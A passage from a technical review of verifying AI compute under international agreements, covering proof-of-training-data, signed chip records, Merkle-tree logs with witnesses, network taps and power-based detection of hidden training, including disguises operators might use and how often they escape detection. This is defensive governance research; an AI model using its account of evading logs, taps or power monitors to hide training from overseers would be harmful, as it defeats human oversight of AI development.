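Stretching the run over more time with fewer chips barely helps the cheater. Each chip is less likely to be in the run, but the verifier gets more rounds of inspection, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5% even if the run takes 100 times as long. Spreading the work over more chips for less time raises the risk of detection. The cheater would do better to borrow a few chips from each of many owners, and the verifier would then have to treat them all as one owner. For a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP hidden among ten million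 chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The formula assumes that the firmware finds and captures the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. The firmware must also tell training from unrelated work such as climate modelling. Until someone solves that problem, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

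### Proof of training data

A snapshot establishes what a model's weights were, but not what data they were trained on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) offer two tools for linking the weights to the data, as part of what they call proof-of-training-data.

The developer first hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result. This final hash is the seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit in the dataset produces a completely different order. If a developer trained on one dataset and later declared another, the checkpoints would therefore not match the declared order.

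The second tool relies on models briefly memorising what they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a piece of text. An item's memorisation score is the average loss on text held back from training, minus the loss on the item. On average, the score is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the item, then fades. A verifier can use this pattern to test whether the model trained on the claimed data just before each checkpoint. Running the new tests on 1% of the items in each stretch of training takes 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

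Choi and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and staged several frauds. When they spliced two runs together, memorisation of the earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. When they invented checkpoints by averaging real ones, the usual peak in memorisation was missing. Undeclared data was harder to catch, because a verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. But adding 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of training, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, moved the weights unusually far, and retraining that stretch exposed the fraud. Modest additions to only a few stretches would escape detection, as would small changes to the weights that plant a backdoor.

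The same memorisation pattern appeared in published models of up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the test still needs to be tried on models as large as those a treaty would cover.

A larger gap is that the seed depends on a dataset that exists before training starts, while developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Log entries for inference might fill part of this gap, since the attempts are model outputs. If the chips that generated those outputs had logged hashes of them, the developer could not easily substitute other data afterwards.

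Later work has also made the comparison stricter. Both 2023 papers accepted an approximate match, because small hardware differences were expected to make a repeated run drift from the original. Cankaya instead proposes that provers avoid operations with unpredictable ordering and log whatever else affects rounding, such as the number of requests a chip processed together. A repeated run could then match the original exactly, so verifiers would not need to allow a margin of error that a cheater could exploit.

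### Inputs, outputs and intermediate values

For inference, the most detailed useful evidence is the tokens (words and word fragments) that enter and leave a model. Hashes of the inputs and outputs commit the prover to the exact text of each exchange, so a verifier can later check what the model was used for. The hashes need salts because many messages are short enough to guess.

Different models can give the same answer, especially if it is one word long. Cankaya therefore suggests adding to the record a compact fingerprint of the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. There may be many thousands of activations at each layer, but a fixed formula can reduce them to a handful of numbers. Another model would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers, even if it gave the same answer.

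These hashes describe only work that the prover declares. A chip could answer users with an approved model and run something else between requests. The operations field, though coarse, helps detect this because the verifier can calculate how many operations the declared inputs and outputs required and compare that number with the metered total.

### How much detail is enough

Cankaya considers FLOP totals, and even the split between training and inference, too coarse for the rules that rival states are likely to want, and asks for records of tokens instead. Commitments to tokens would also let a verifier apply new rules or better software to last year's work.

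Coarser entries are enough for compute-accounting proposals such as Scher and Thiergart's, which mainly need to account for chip-hours. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report how much compute they use for purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that auditors verify the reports. Lifland thinks nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching chips off, depends on such verified reports, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored compute to break the rules.

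Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different verifiers. An auditor with the company's permission can read detailed entries and publish only totals. If the verifier is a rival state, which can't read the entries, the signed record has to commit the prover to any detail that state may later want to check.

For the first situation, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a database that the company keeps without any signatures from the chips. Every entry gives the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, and the other fields depend on the workload.

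| Workload | User | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job; jobs and agents it started in turn |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Internal access key | As for customers, plus any research jobs it launched |
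| Monitoring for misuse | Owner | Model; tokens; transcript; workloads monitored |

The company leaves out transcripts where it has promised a user not to retain data. It converts hours on different chips to a common unit, and AI systems and people decide which jobs could make AI more capable. It publishes the totals about every two weeks. In the example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, another 2% goes to customer traffic that is later used in training, and 7% is idle. The company also describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders can judge whether it classed them correctly.

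Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version couldn't verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong motive to cheat. Their main worries include misclassified research and compute outside the company. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure, but this is an estimate for an audit that nobody has yet carried out. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

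If the 6% is a share of all compute, the error would be tolerable for its intended purpose, capping the share that goes to capabilities research. A company that reported 15% might be at 21%, still far below the 66% in the example. But the error would be far too large for enforcing a limit on a single training run, because 6% of the example fleet is 12,000 accelerators, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 24 days. Signed records from the chips would give the auditor an independent total to compare with the company's GPU-hours.

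### A sample record

No standard defines the layout of a record that combines all these fields. The 200-byte record below is one possible version for the example fleet. It covers a minute in which an accelerator ran an approved model to answer users.

| Field | Bytes | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Record format | 1 | Version 1 |
| Class of workload | 1 | Inference |
| Firmware version | 2 | 31 |
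| Device ID | 8 | Accelerator 48,213 |
| Counter | 4 | 130,482 |
| Start time | 4 | 1 December 2026, 14:02:00 UTC |
| Licence number | 4 | 13 |
| Operations | 8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Hash of weights | 32 | Matches a shard of approved model 7 |
| Salted hash of inputs | 32 | Covers all tokens received in the minute |
| Salted hash of outputs | 32 | Covers all tokens produced in the minute |
| Fingerprint of activations | 8 | Four rounded numbers from the last pass through the model |
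| Signature | 64 | Covers the other 136 bytes |

The prover keeps the tokens, the salts and the settings needed to repeat the work. The verifier can cross-check some fields without them. At one record a minute, a week produces 10,080 records. If each record covers 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, the week's total is about 2.4 × 10²⁰, the weekly allowance of a single licence.

A training record could use the same layout. The input hash would cover the batch of training data, and the weights field would stay empty except when a snapshot is due. With one snapshot every ten days, about one record in 14,400 would use that field.

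## How the log is protected against rewriting and omission

A signature on a record prevents anyone from editing it unnoticed, but the operator could still delete the record or show different readers different versions of the log. Preventing this depends on how the log links its records and who holds copies.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes the party keeping the log is completely untrustworthy. The keeper can always alter or destroy files on its own machines, so the aim is to make sure others notice. The keeper must therefore publish a short, signed commitment to the entire log as it grows.

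### Hash chains

The simplest way to produce such a commitment is a hash chain. The keeper joins each new record to the previous hash and hashes the two together:

*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the new record, *C*ᵢ is the new commitment, and ‖ means "followed by". Changing record 5 changes the hash made from it and every later hash, so a verifier who had kept only the latest hash would notice.

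Proving that one record belongs to the chain takes a lot of data, because the keeper has to send a hash for every record that came after it. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million events, the proof for a randomly chosen event would take 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. For one day of the example fleet's records, with longer hashes, the average proof would take about 4.6 gigabytes.

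A chain still works well within a single accelerator, which writes only 1,440 records a day. If the accelerator signs each record together with the previous record's hash, the operator can't reorder the records or remove one from the middle. The stored records don't get any longer, because the verifier can compute the extra hash.

### A Merkle tree of eight records

Checking the records of a whole fleet takes far less computation with a Merkle tree. The keeper hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, is left. The root commits the keeper to every record in the tree.

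The best-known logs built this way belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A company that issues certificates may give one to someone who doesn't own the website, by mistake or because hackers have broken in. The logs are public, so the website's owner can find the false certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) sets out exact rules for the tree and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

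A real hash has up to 78 digits, so the example below uses a toy version with two. The toy hash combines a pair by multiplying the left number by 7 and the right number by 3, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. For instance, 14 and 62 give 98 + 186 = 284, so the value above them is 84.

```
Root                        38
                  52                  58
             84        88        59        15
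Hashes     14  62    35  81    27  90    53  48
Records     1   2     3   4     5   6     7   8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. Suppose the verifier holds the root, 38, and asks for record 4. The operator sends the record and three other values: 35, 84 and 58.

1. The verifier hashes record 4 and gets 81.
2. Combining 35 and 81 gives 488, so 88.
3. Combining 84 and 88 gives 852, so 52.
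4. Combining 52 and 58 gives 538, so 38, which matches the root.

If the operator had altered record 4 so that its hash was 82, the same steps would have given 91, 61 and finally 01. A cheat could easily find three other values that lead back to 38 when hashes have only two digits, but nobody can when they have 256 bits. Laurie and colleagues also add a different prefix when hashing a record than when hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a value from the middle of the tree as a record.

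A consistency proof shows that a new log extends an old one without changing it. Suppose the verifier last checked the log when it had six records and its root was 41. The operator now sends 52, 59 and 15. The verifier combines 52 and 59 and gets 41, the old root. It then combines 59 and 15 to get 58, and 52 and 58 to get 38, the new root. Since 52 and 59 cover the first six records and lead to both roots, those records have not changed.

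Both kinds of proof grow slowly as the log grows. An inclusion proof needs at most one more hash each time the log doubles in size. A consistency proof for a log of *n* records needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up.

### Storage for the example fleet

The example fleet's log grows by 57.6 gigabytes a day, or about 21 terabytes a year. A day's log has more than 2²⁸ records but fewer than 2²⁹, so an inclusion proof needs at most 29 hashes of 32 bytes, or 928 bytes. If the operator kept a whole year in one tree, the proof would need 37 hashes. A verifier who sampled 288 records a day would receive only about 325 kilobytes of records and proofs.

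Speed isn't an obstacle either. The fleet produces 3,333 records a second. On one core of an ordinary processor from the 2000s, Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second when it signed a new commitment after each one, and 38,000 when it didn't compute or sign commitments. The keeper of a compute log could sign one commitment a minute, so even that old processor would be fast enough.

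Signatures that can withstand quantum computers make the log much larger. The 64-byte signature in the sample record is a conventional one, and a large quantum computer could work out the private key behind it. The *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, published in 2024 by the US standards institute NIST, specifies a replacement called ML-DSA, with signatures of 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes depending on the security level. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies another, SLH-DSA, with signatures of 7,856 to 49,856 bytes. SLH-DSA has the advantage of relying only on the strength of hash functions, which the Merkle tree already depends on.

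The table shows the daily size of the log with the smallest signature of each type. The rest of the record stays at 136 bytes.

| Time between records | Records a day | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Conventional signatures | ML-DSA | SLH-DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17.3 billion | 35 | 3.5 TB | 44 TB | 138 TB |
| 1 minute | 288 million | 29 | 58 GB | 736 GB | 2.3 TB |
| 1 hour | 4.8 million | 23 | 1 GB | 12 GB | 38 GB |
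| 1 day | 200,000 | 18 | 40 MB | 511 MB | 1.6 GB |

Most of this growth is avoidable. Each accelerator could collect an hour of records in a small Merkle tree and sign only the root. With ML-DSA, the fleet's log would then come to about 51 gigabytes a day, less than it takes now with a conventional signature on every record. IETF's *SLH-DSA-MTL-DNSSEC* (2026), a draft for the internet's domain name system, uses the same method, so most answers carry a short Merkle proof and only an occasional one carries a full signature. The drawback for a compute log is that up to an hour of records would sit unsigned in the accelerator, where a crash could destroy them.

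NIST also plans smaller hash-based signatures. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes versions that limit each key to 2²⁴ signatures, about 16.8 million. An accelerator signing once a minute would take 32 years to reach that limit. But in *Smaller SLH-DSA* (Dang, 2025), the planned 3,856-byte signature takes about 14 seconds on a machine that could produce the standard 7,856-byte one in a tenth of a second. The small security processor on an accelerator would probably be slower still. The NIST draft intends these versions for signing software and certificates, and doesn't approve them for general use.

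Old records need quantum-resistant signatures less than future ones do. If someone used a quantum computer in 2035 to forge a record dated 2027, the forgery would not match any of the roots that verifiers had stored since 2027. But chips installed today may still be signing records in the 2030s, and changing their built-in signature method could be difficult.

### Conflicting views and witnesses

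A reader who has saved an old Merkle root can detect later rewriting of the log, but the operator can still build two trees and show them to different readers. Under an agreement among several states, for example, an operator could show one state a log in which 1,000 accelerators served customers and another state a log in which the same accelerators were switched off, and each log would pass every inclusion and consistency check.

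Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a log could defeat the auditing in Certificate Transparency, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until better mechanisms exist. Requiring proof from several logs is a partial defence, because a cheat would have to corrupt all of them.

Readers can also compare the roots they receive, a practice called gossip. Two different signed roots for the same number of records prove that the keeper cheated, and the keeper can't deny its signature. Crosby and Wallach suggest either gossip or publishing each root somewhere everyone will see the same copy, such as a newspaper. In their version of gossip, whoever adds a record immediately forwards the new root to an auditor. An accelerator can't do this on its own, because the operator controls every cable that leaves it. The comparison therefore has to happen outside the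 data centre.

Independent parties called witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness keeps the last root it approved and requires a consistency proof before countersigning a new one. For a day of the example fleet's records, the proof is at most 30 hashes, and the witness doesn't need to see the records themselves. Readers reject any root without enough countersignatures.

Suppose readers require countersignatures from four of five witnesses. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so an operator would need at least three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting roots approved. In general, two groups of *k* out of *n* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members. If readers required only three of the five, a single dishonest witness could be enough. But a higher requirement makes the log easier to block, since with four out of five, any two witnesses could stop it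 by refusing to sign.

A "distributed" log adds to a Merkle tree by having several parties vouch that every reader sees the same history. This adds less between two states, because each state's log has only one foreign reader. The two states are more likely to dispute whether a root arrived at all, so the verifier should sign a receipt for every root it receives.

### Who holds the copies

In the simplest arrangement, the operator keeps the full records, and the rival state keeps either the roots alone or the roots and the hash of each record. Keeping all the hashes takes 9.2 gigabytes a day for the example fleet and lets the verifier rebuild the tree without asking for proofs. Neither party can alter the other's copy. If the copies disagree, the operator's signature shows which root it sent. Signatures cannot settle a dispute in which the operator says it sent a root and the verifier refuses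 to give a receipt.

A third body could settle that dispute, because the operator could send it the same root at the same time. Such a body might exist anyway, since Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, think that using FlexHEG between states would eventually require an international body to standardise the design, oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. The verifier could use the registry to find missing records, which it can't do without a list of the chips that should be reporting. Both states would have to trust the body's staff, and spies would have a strong interest in its files, so it should hold only the roots and leave the records with the operator.

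A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, using a protocol to agree on each new entry. An operator would need to post only one root an hour, or 768 bytes a day, rather than all 288 million daily records. Everyone would see the same roots in the same order, and rewriting them later would require control of much of the network. But both states would then rely on computers that neither controls, and a newspaper notice would provide much the same benefit. For an agreement among a few states, copies on both sides and a handful of witnesses seem enough.

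### Altered, deleted and unwritten records

The Merkle tree exposes a changed record only once someone outside the operator's control holds a root that covers it. Until then, only the chip's own signature protects the record. Someone must also do the checking. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows a commitment will never be audited can freely tamper with the records under it, so every commitment must have some chance of an audit. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) similarly says that storing attestations where nobody looks does nothing for security.

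Deletion is harder to catch because the operator can discard a record before it reaches the tree. The tree is then a valid commitment to an incomplete log. The counter in each record reveals the gap if later records arrive, but not if the operator discards everything a chip produces from some moment on. To detect that, the verifier needs every registered chip, even an idle one, to send a heartbeat, such as FlexHEG's regular "all OK" signal.

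One way to make missing records detectable is to give each accelerator a fixed place in the tree for every minute. If no record arrives, the operator must put a signed blank entry in that place. Random sampling would then detect missing records as readily as false ones.

The tree can also record the number of blanks. In what Crosby and Wallach call Merkle aggregation, each value in the tree includes a summary of everything below it, and the hashes cover these summaries. If the summary is the number of blanks, the root commits the operator to a total for the day. A verifier who checks an inclusion proof also checks the sums along the path from the record to the root. If the summary instead records whether a branch contains any training records, the operator can hand over all such records and prove that the list is complete, because every omitted branch is marked "none".

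The same method lets an operator delete old records with permission. The operator keeps the top of each deleted branch, whose summary shows that the branch held nothing the rules required the operator to keep. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98% of a log of four million events, which shrank the tree to 2.3% of its original size. The operator can no longer produce proofs for roots that date from the deleted stretch, so verifiers must finish checking those roots before the deletion.

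Blanks in the log can also be innocent, because accelerators break down, but an operator could use real breakdowns as cover for unrecorded computation. If 1% of the example fleet is out of order at any time, 2,000 accelerators are producing no records. The same number of working accelerators could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 145 days at their usual speed. Aarne and Petrie describe a more extreme version, the "missing chips problem", in which a government claims that some chips were lost when it has moved them to a secret site. They suggest denying those chips a licence to operate, which restores some confidence if the loss was genuine. If chips don't need a licence to operate, inspectors would have to see the broken hardware.

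A chip that can stop itself would offer stronger protection against deletion. When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time, and anyone who has seen the promise can later demand an inclusion proof. An accelerator could require the same proof, with the witnesses' countersignatures, for its last hour of records and stop running without it. An operator who suppressed records would then lose the use of the chip. However, a fault in the log or a dispute among the witnesses might stop the entire fleet.

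No log structure can reveal a computation that was never recorded. If an operator runs a job on an unregistered chip, or bypasses the recorder on a registered one, the log has no altered entry or gap to detect. Certificate Transparency partly solves this problem for certificates because browsers can reject any that lack proof of logging, but an unlogged computation still produces its result. Detecting such work requires evidence from outside the chip, such as network traffic and power use.

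FlexHEG devices could do part of what the browser does. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices could refuse to share an advanced model with any device that can't prove it runs suitable firmware. They could also reject weights without a logged history. This would protect models trained on such devices, but it wouldn't stop a state from training a new model on unregistered hardware.

### Who decides changes of the rules

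An agreement also has to settle who may change the record format, the key registry, the list of witnesses and the chips' firmware. A party that could change these on its own could undermine the log without breaking any hash, for example by adding a witness it controls or installing firmware that leaves out a field.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish verification-based agreements from ruleset-based ones. Under a verification-based agreement, chips only provide evidence. A state can withhold it, and the others can suspend their own compliance in response. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and participating states must sign any change to the rules.

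Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably make for a more stable agreement than blocking. With verification, each side can abandon the rules as soon as it catches the other cheating, so the cheater gains only a small lead. A state that had secretly found a way around blocking could refuse to sign any change and leave its rivals' chips locked. The main exception to this argument is a violation so quick that it brings a decisive advantage before anyone can react. They consider this implausible if verification is close to real time, since the violation would have to succeed within hours. A compute log meets that condition only if the checks are also quick, because roots that arrive every minute are of little help if the verifier takes a month to investigate a mismatch.

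Where changes need signatures, the states must decide how many. Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires a signature from every member of a small group of approvers. These would probably be major states or blocs, and smaller states might share one approver. Requiring every signature protects each approver from hostile rules, but it also means new restrictions must wait for the approver least worried about the risk. Alternatively, changes could be put to a vote. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four to block it alone, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having that many.

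Because FlexHEG chips could stop working when they miss a required update, one approver might shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. To prevent this, a majority of approvers could extend the life of the current version. But if an extension needs only one or a few signatures, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and use it in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

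Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies. One is to require more signatures for an extension, which makes secret extensions harder but also makes it easier for a few approvers to gain leverage over the others by refusing to sign. Chips could attest which version they run, though an owner could claim that some chips had been lost. Each approver's signing key could also be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions.

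A Merkle tree log could close much of the same loophole. Chips could accept a rule change or an extension only with proof that it appeared in a witnessed public log. An approver could still sign a secret extension, but no chip would use it until every other state could see it. The Trusted Computing Group recommends such logs for the software that cloud companies install, so that an operator can't quietly deploy a malicious version and hide it later. Rule changes would add only a few entries a year, so every participating state could keep a complete copy and read each entry.

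## Recorders and sensors placed outside the chip

An operator who bypasses the recorder on an accelerator can compute without leaving a gap in the log. Several designs from 2026 therefore treat the accelerator as untrusted and record the traffic entering and leaving it, which would make it hard for the operator to get the results of secret work out unnoticed. If recorded links are the accelerators' only outside connections, the operator has to account for everything that crossed them.

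The usual recorder is a network tap, and stock exchanges have used them for years. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives the example of Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange and has disclosed that it uses dozens of taps to capture and timestamp traffic. Financial regulators require complete records because traders may try to hide what they did. Using a tap for a treaty is harder, because neither state would take the other's word that the device works as claimed.

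### One packet through a tap

Suppose a chatbot's reply begins with the word "Hello".

1. An accelerator generates the word. Software on the server wraps it in about 250 bytes of standard formatting, and the network software adds headers, which include addresses and a sequence number.
2. On its way out, the packet reaches the tap. Cankaya and colleagues would put the tap just inside the gateway that encrypts traffic for the internet, where the text is still readable.
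3. The tap copies the packet. A passive tap splits off some of the light in an optical fibre, and the rest carries on, slightly dimmer. An active tap receives the packet and sends it out again, which adds a delay but allows the tap to change headers and timing.
4. The tap finds the end of the headers and hashes the contents. It should hash many packets together, because anyone could guess the contents of a packet with one word in it.
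5. The tap adds the time, signs the result and sends it to the verifier. The prover receives a copy of the hash and keeps the contents.
6. The packet continues to the gateway and then to the user.

The tap doesn't interpret the text, so its circuits can be simple enough for engineers to inspect. For the same reason, its record contains a time, a link and a hash, but no count of operations or fingerprint of the weights in an accelerator's memory.

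### Traffic between the data centre and the outside

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic between the machines inside it east-west. North-south links carry users' requests, the replies and administrators' commands. These links carry surprisingly little data for a large AI site, because text is compact.

Cankaya's estimate starts from output rates published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At those rates, a unit of 256 accelerators produces about 385,000 tokens a second. With 250 bytes of formatted text per token, the unit sends out 0.77 gigabits a second, which a cheap network card can handle. A site the size of the example fleet has about 780 such units and sends out about 600 gigabits a second.

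To allow for other kinds of traffic, Cankaya multiplies this by 100. Recording the resulting 60 terabits a second would take about 150 mid-range FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in all. xAI's Colossus 1 site, which has 200,000 accelerators, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01% to the cost. Cankaya had no measurements of traffic at the edge of a real site, but even if traffic were another 100 times higher, the taps would cost only about 1% as much as the site.

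These figures cover only parts, not the guards, cameras and inspections needed to make sure no other cable leaves the building. Those could easily cost more than the taps.

Hashing can keep up with fast network links. One hashing circuit on an FPGA handles about 34 gigabits a second, so twelve are enough for a 400-gigabit link. Those twelve occupy about 13% of a mid-range FPGA, and reading the headers takes another 5–10%. By the same arithmetic, an 800-gigabit link would need 24 circuits, or about a quarter of the FPGA. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* benchmarks the task on more ordinary equipment, including CPUs and network cards with their own processors.

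The prover needs much more storage than the verifier. At 600 gigabits a second, the example fleet outputs 6.5 petabytes a day, while one 32-byte hash per megabyte takes up about 207 gigabytes. But most of the 6.5 petabytes is repeated formatting. If the prover stored only the tokens, at four bytes each, and rebuilt the formatting when challenged, it would need about 104 terabytes a day, plus a similar amount for users' requests.

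### Traffic between the machines inside

A record of north-south traffic doesn't directly reveal a secret computation. East-west taps can supply evidence of the computation itself, but they cost more.

| Traffic | Contents | Amount recorded | Parts, as a share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-south | Requests, replies, administrators' commands | Hashes of everything | Under 0.01% |
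| East-west, storage network | Model weights, datasets, checkpoints | Hashes of everything | About 0.3–0.5% |
| East-west, compute network | Gradients, activations | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |

Taps on the storage network would help a verifier notice an undeclared model, because its weights must travel from the disks to the accelerators. Cankaya thinks taps could hash all this traffic because it comes in bursts. DeepSeek's storage system averages about 3 gigabytes a second and peaks at about 40, so several units can share the same processors as long as the operator doesn't saturate all their links at once. The parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $60,000 for a 256-accelerator unit worth $12 million.

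The compute network carries far too much traffic to record in full. The links from one such unit to others can carry 205 terabits a second, or about 2.2 exabytes a day. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. A 0.01% sample is about 20 gigabits a second, which a single FPGA can process. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price.

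The operator can't predict which link the switch will choose, and a single captured gradient contains so many numbers that it is practically unique. If the operator labels each transfer with the job, layer and training step, a verifier can compare the sample with the declared run. The recorder may have to store the sample itself rather than a hash, because the operator might be unable to regenerate the gradient exactly.

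A tap also misses traffic that stays below its level of the network. Google connects more than 9,000 of its TPUs in a single pod, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending any traffic through a tap on the links between pods.

The supply of optical switches is another constraint. By 2027 the world may have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Sampling the compute network for all of that hardware would take about 390,000 optical switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore proposes installing north-south taps first, storage taps over the following months or year, and compute taps over several years.

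### Copper, dim light, encryption and headers

Accelerators in the same rack often communicate through copper cables, which a passive splitter can't tap. A copper tap has to decode the electrical signal and send it again. The switch maker could add a copying circuit to its chips, or a company that makes retimers, which refresh fading signals, could add an output for the copy. Cankaya expects either change to take at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. A retimer would also delay the signal by 60 nanoseconds or more.

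This blind spot is growing. Nvidia sells racks that connect 72 accelerators by copper and plans a version called NVL576. Cankaya thinks one NVL576 could train a frontier model, by early 2026 standards, without any optical links.

Optical links pose a different problem because they have little light to spare. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light to a recorder weakens the original signal by slightly more than that, because some light is also lost where the fibres join. Diverting 5% is safer for the link but gives the recorder half as much light. Single-mode fibre, the usual type between units, can tolerate either. The cheaper multimode fibre common within units generally can't, and replacing it throughout an existing data centre would cost about 1% of the total. Cankaya expects splitters to raise the failure rate even on single-mode fibre, because some links in data from Meta already receive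 much less light than others. One failed link can interrupt training on many machines.

Encryption often doesn't prevent a verifier from reading tapped traffic. North-south traffic is often already unencrypted at the point where a tap would sit, and most accelerators other than Nvidia's don't encrypt the traffic between them. Where the operator holds the keys, it can store them and hand them over with the data when the verifier issues a challenge. But if a trusted execution environment creates temporary keys and hides them from the operator, nobody may be able to decrypt the traffic afterwards. Nvidia is moving towards such systems. An agreement could require the operator to leave tapped links unencrypted, but customers would then lose the hardware's protection against the operator.

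Headers are a problem because the prover must be able to reproduce the exact bits behind a hash. They contain port numbers, sequence numbers and other values, some of them random, which network software normally discards soon after use. Even an honest prover would fail the challenge if the hash covered a discarded value. The prover could store all the headers, which roughly triples the storage needed, or the tap could hash only the contents. But an operator could then hide messages in the unhashed headers, so an active tap would also need to overwrite them.

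### Detecting work from the power supply

Network taps can't record work whose traffic never reaches them, and an operator might hide instructions and results inside messages that look legitimate. In both cases, the accelerators must still draw current to do the work.

Accelerators report their own power use, but the operator's software reads the sensor and could replay readings from an earlier, permitted job. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update in each step, which doesn't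 happen during inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. In the fourth, the operator trained a small set of add-on weights and mixed the updates with ordinary inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%.

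A detector trained on examples of forbidden work could miss a new disguise that a state invents, because nobody has recorded it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this by training the detector only on the current that permitted work draws, and flagging anything that doesn't fit.

Kimpson recorded the current supplied to a GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or running inference, and fitted a detector to only the idle and inference recordings. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, after a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

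One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at the rate it implies, the example fleet would produce about 545,000 false alarms a day. An alarm therefore can't count as proof of a violation, but the verifier could use it to decide which records to check. False alarms would probably be scattered across the fleet, while a secret training run would set off alarms on the same accelerators repeatedly.

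The method also depends on the reference recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the false alarms make the failure obvious. When Kimpson omitted idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the reference recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training and raise no alarms on declared work, so nobody would have reason to suspect a fault.

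Monitoring each accelerator in the example fleet separately would require 200,000 probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) investigate whether a single meter on a site's power supply could detect training instead. In a large training run, the accelerators alternate between computing and exchanging gradients about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in step. The frequency of this cycle drifts, so the researchers adapted a sonar method for tracking a tone that changes in frequency.

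In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Varying the amount of computation in each step to an extreme degree was the only one of eight disguises that worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of the runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

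The meter detects a regular rhythm, whatever the cause, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. These results come from a model of a data centre in which one job uses 90% of the AI power and smaller training runs are part of the background. A secret run on 1,000 of the example fleet's 200,000 accelerators would probably be indistinguishable from that background.

### Memory challenges and wiping

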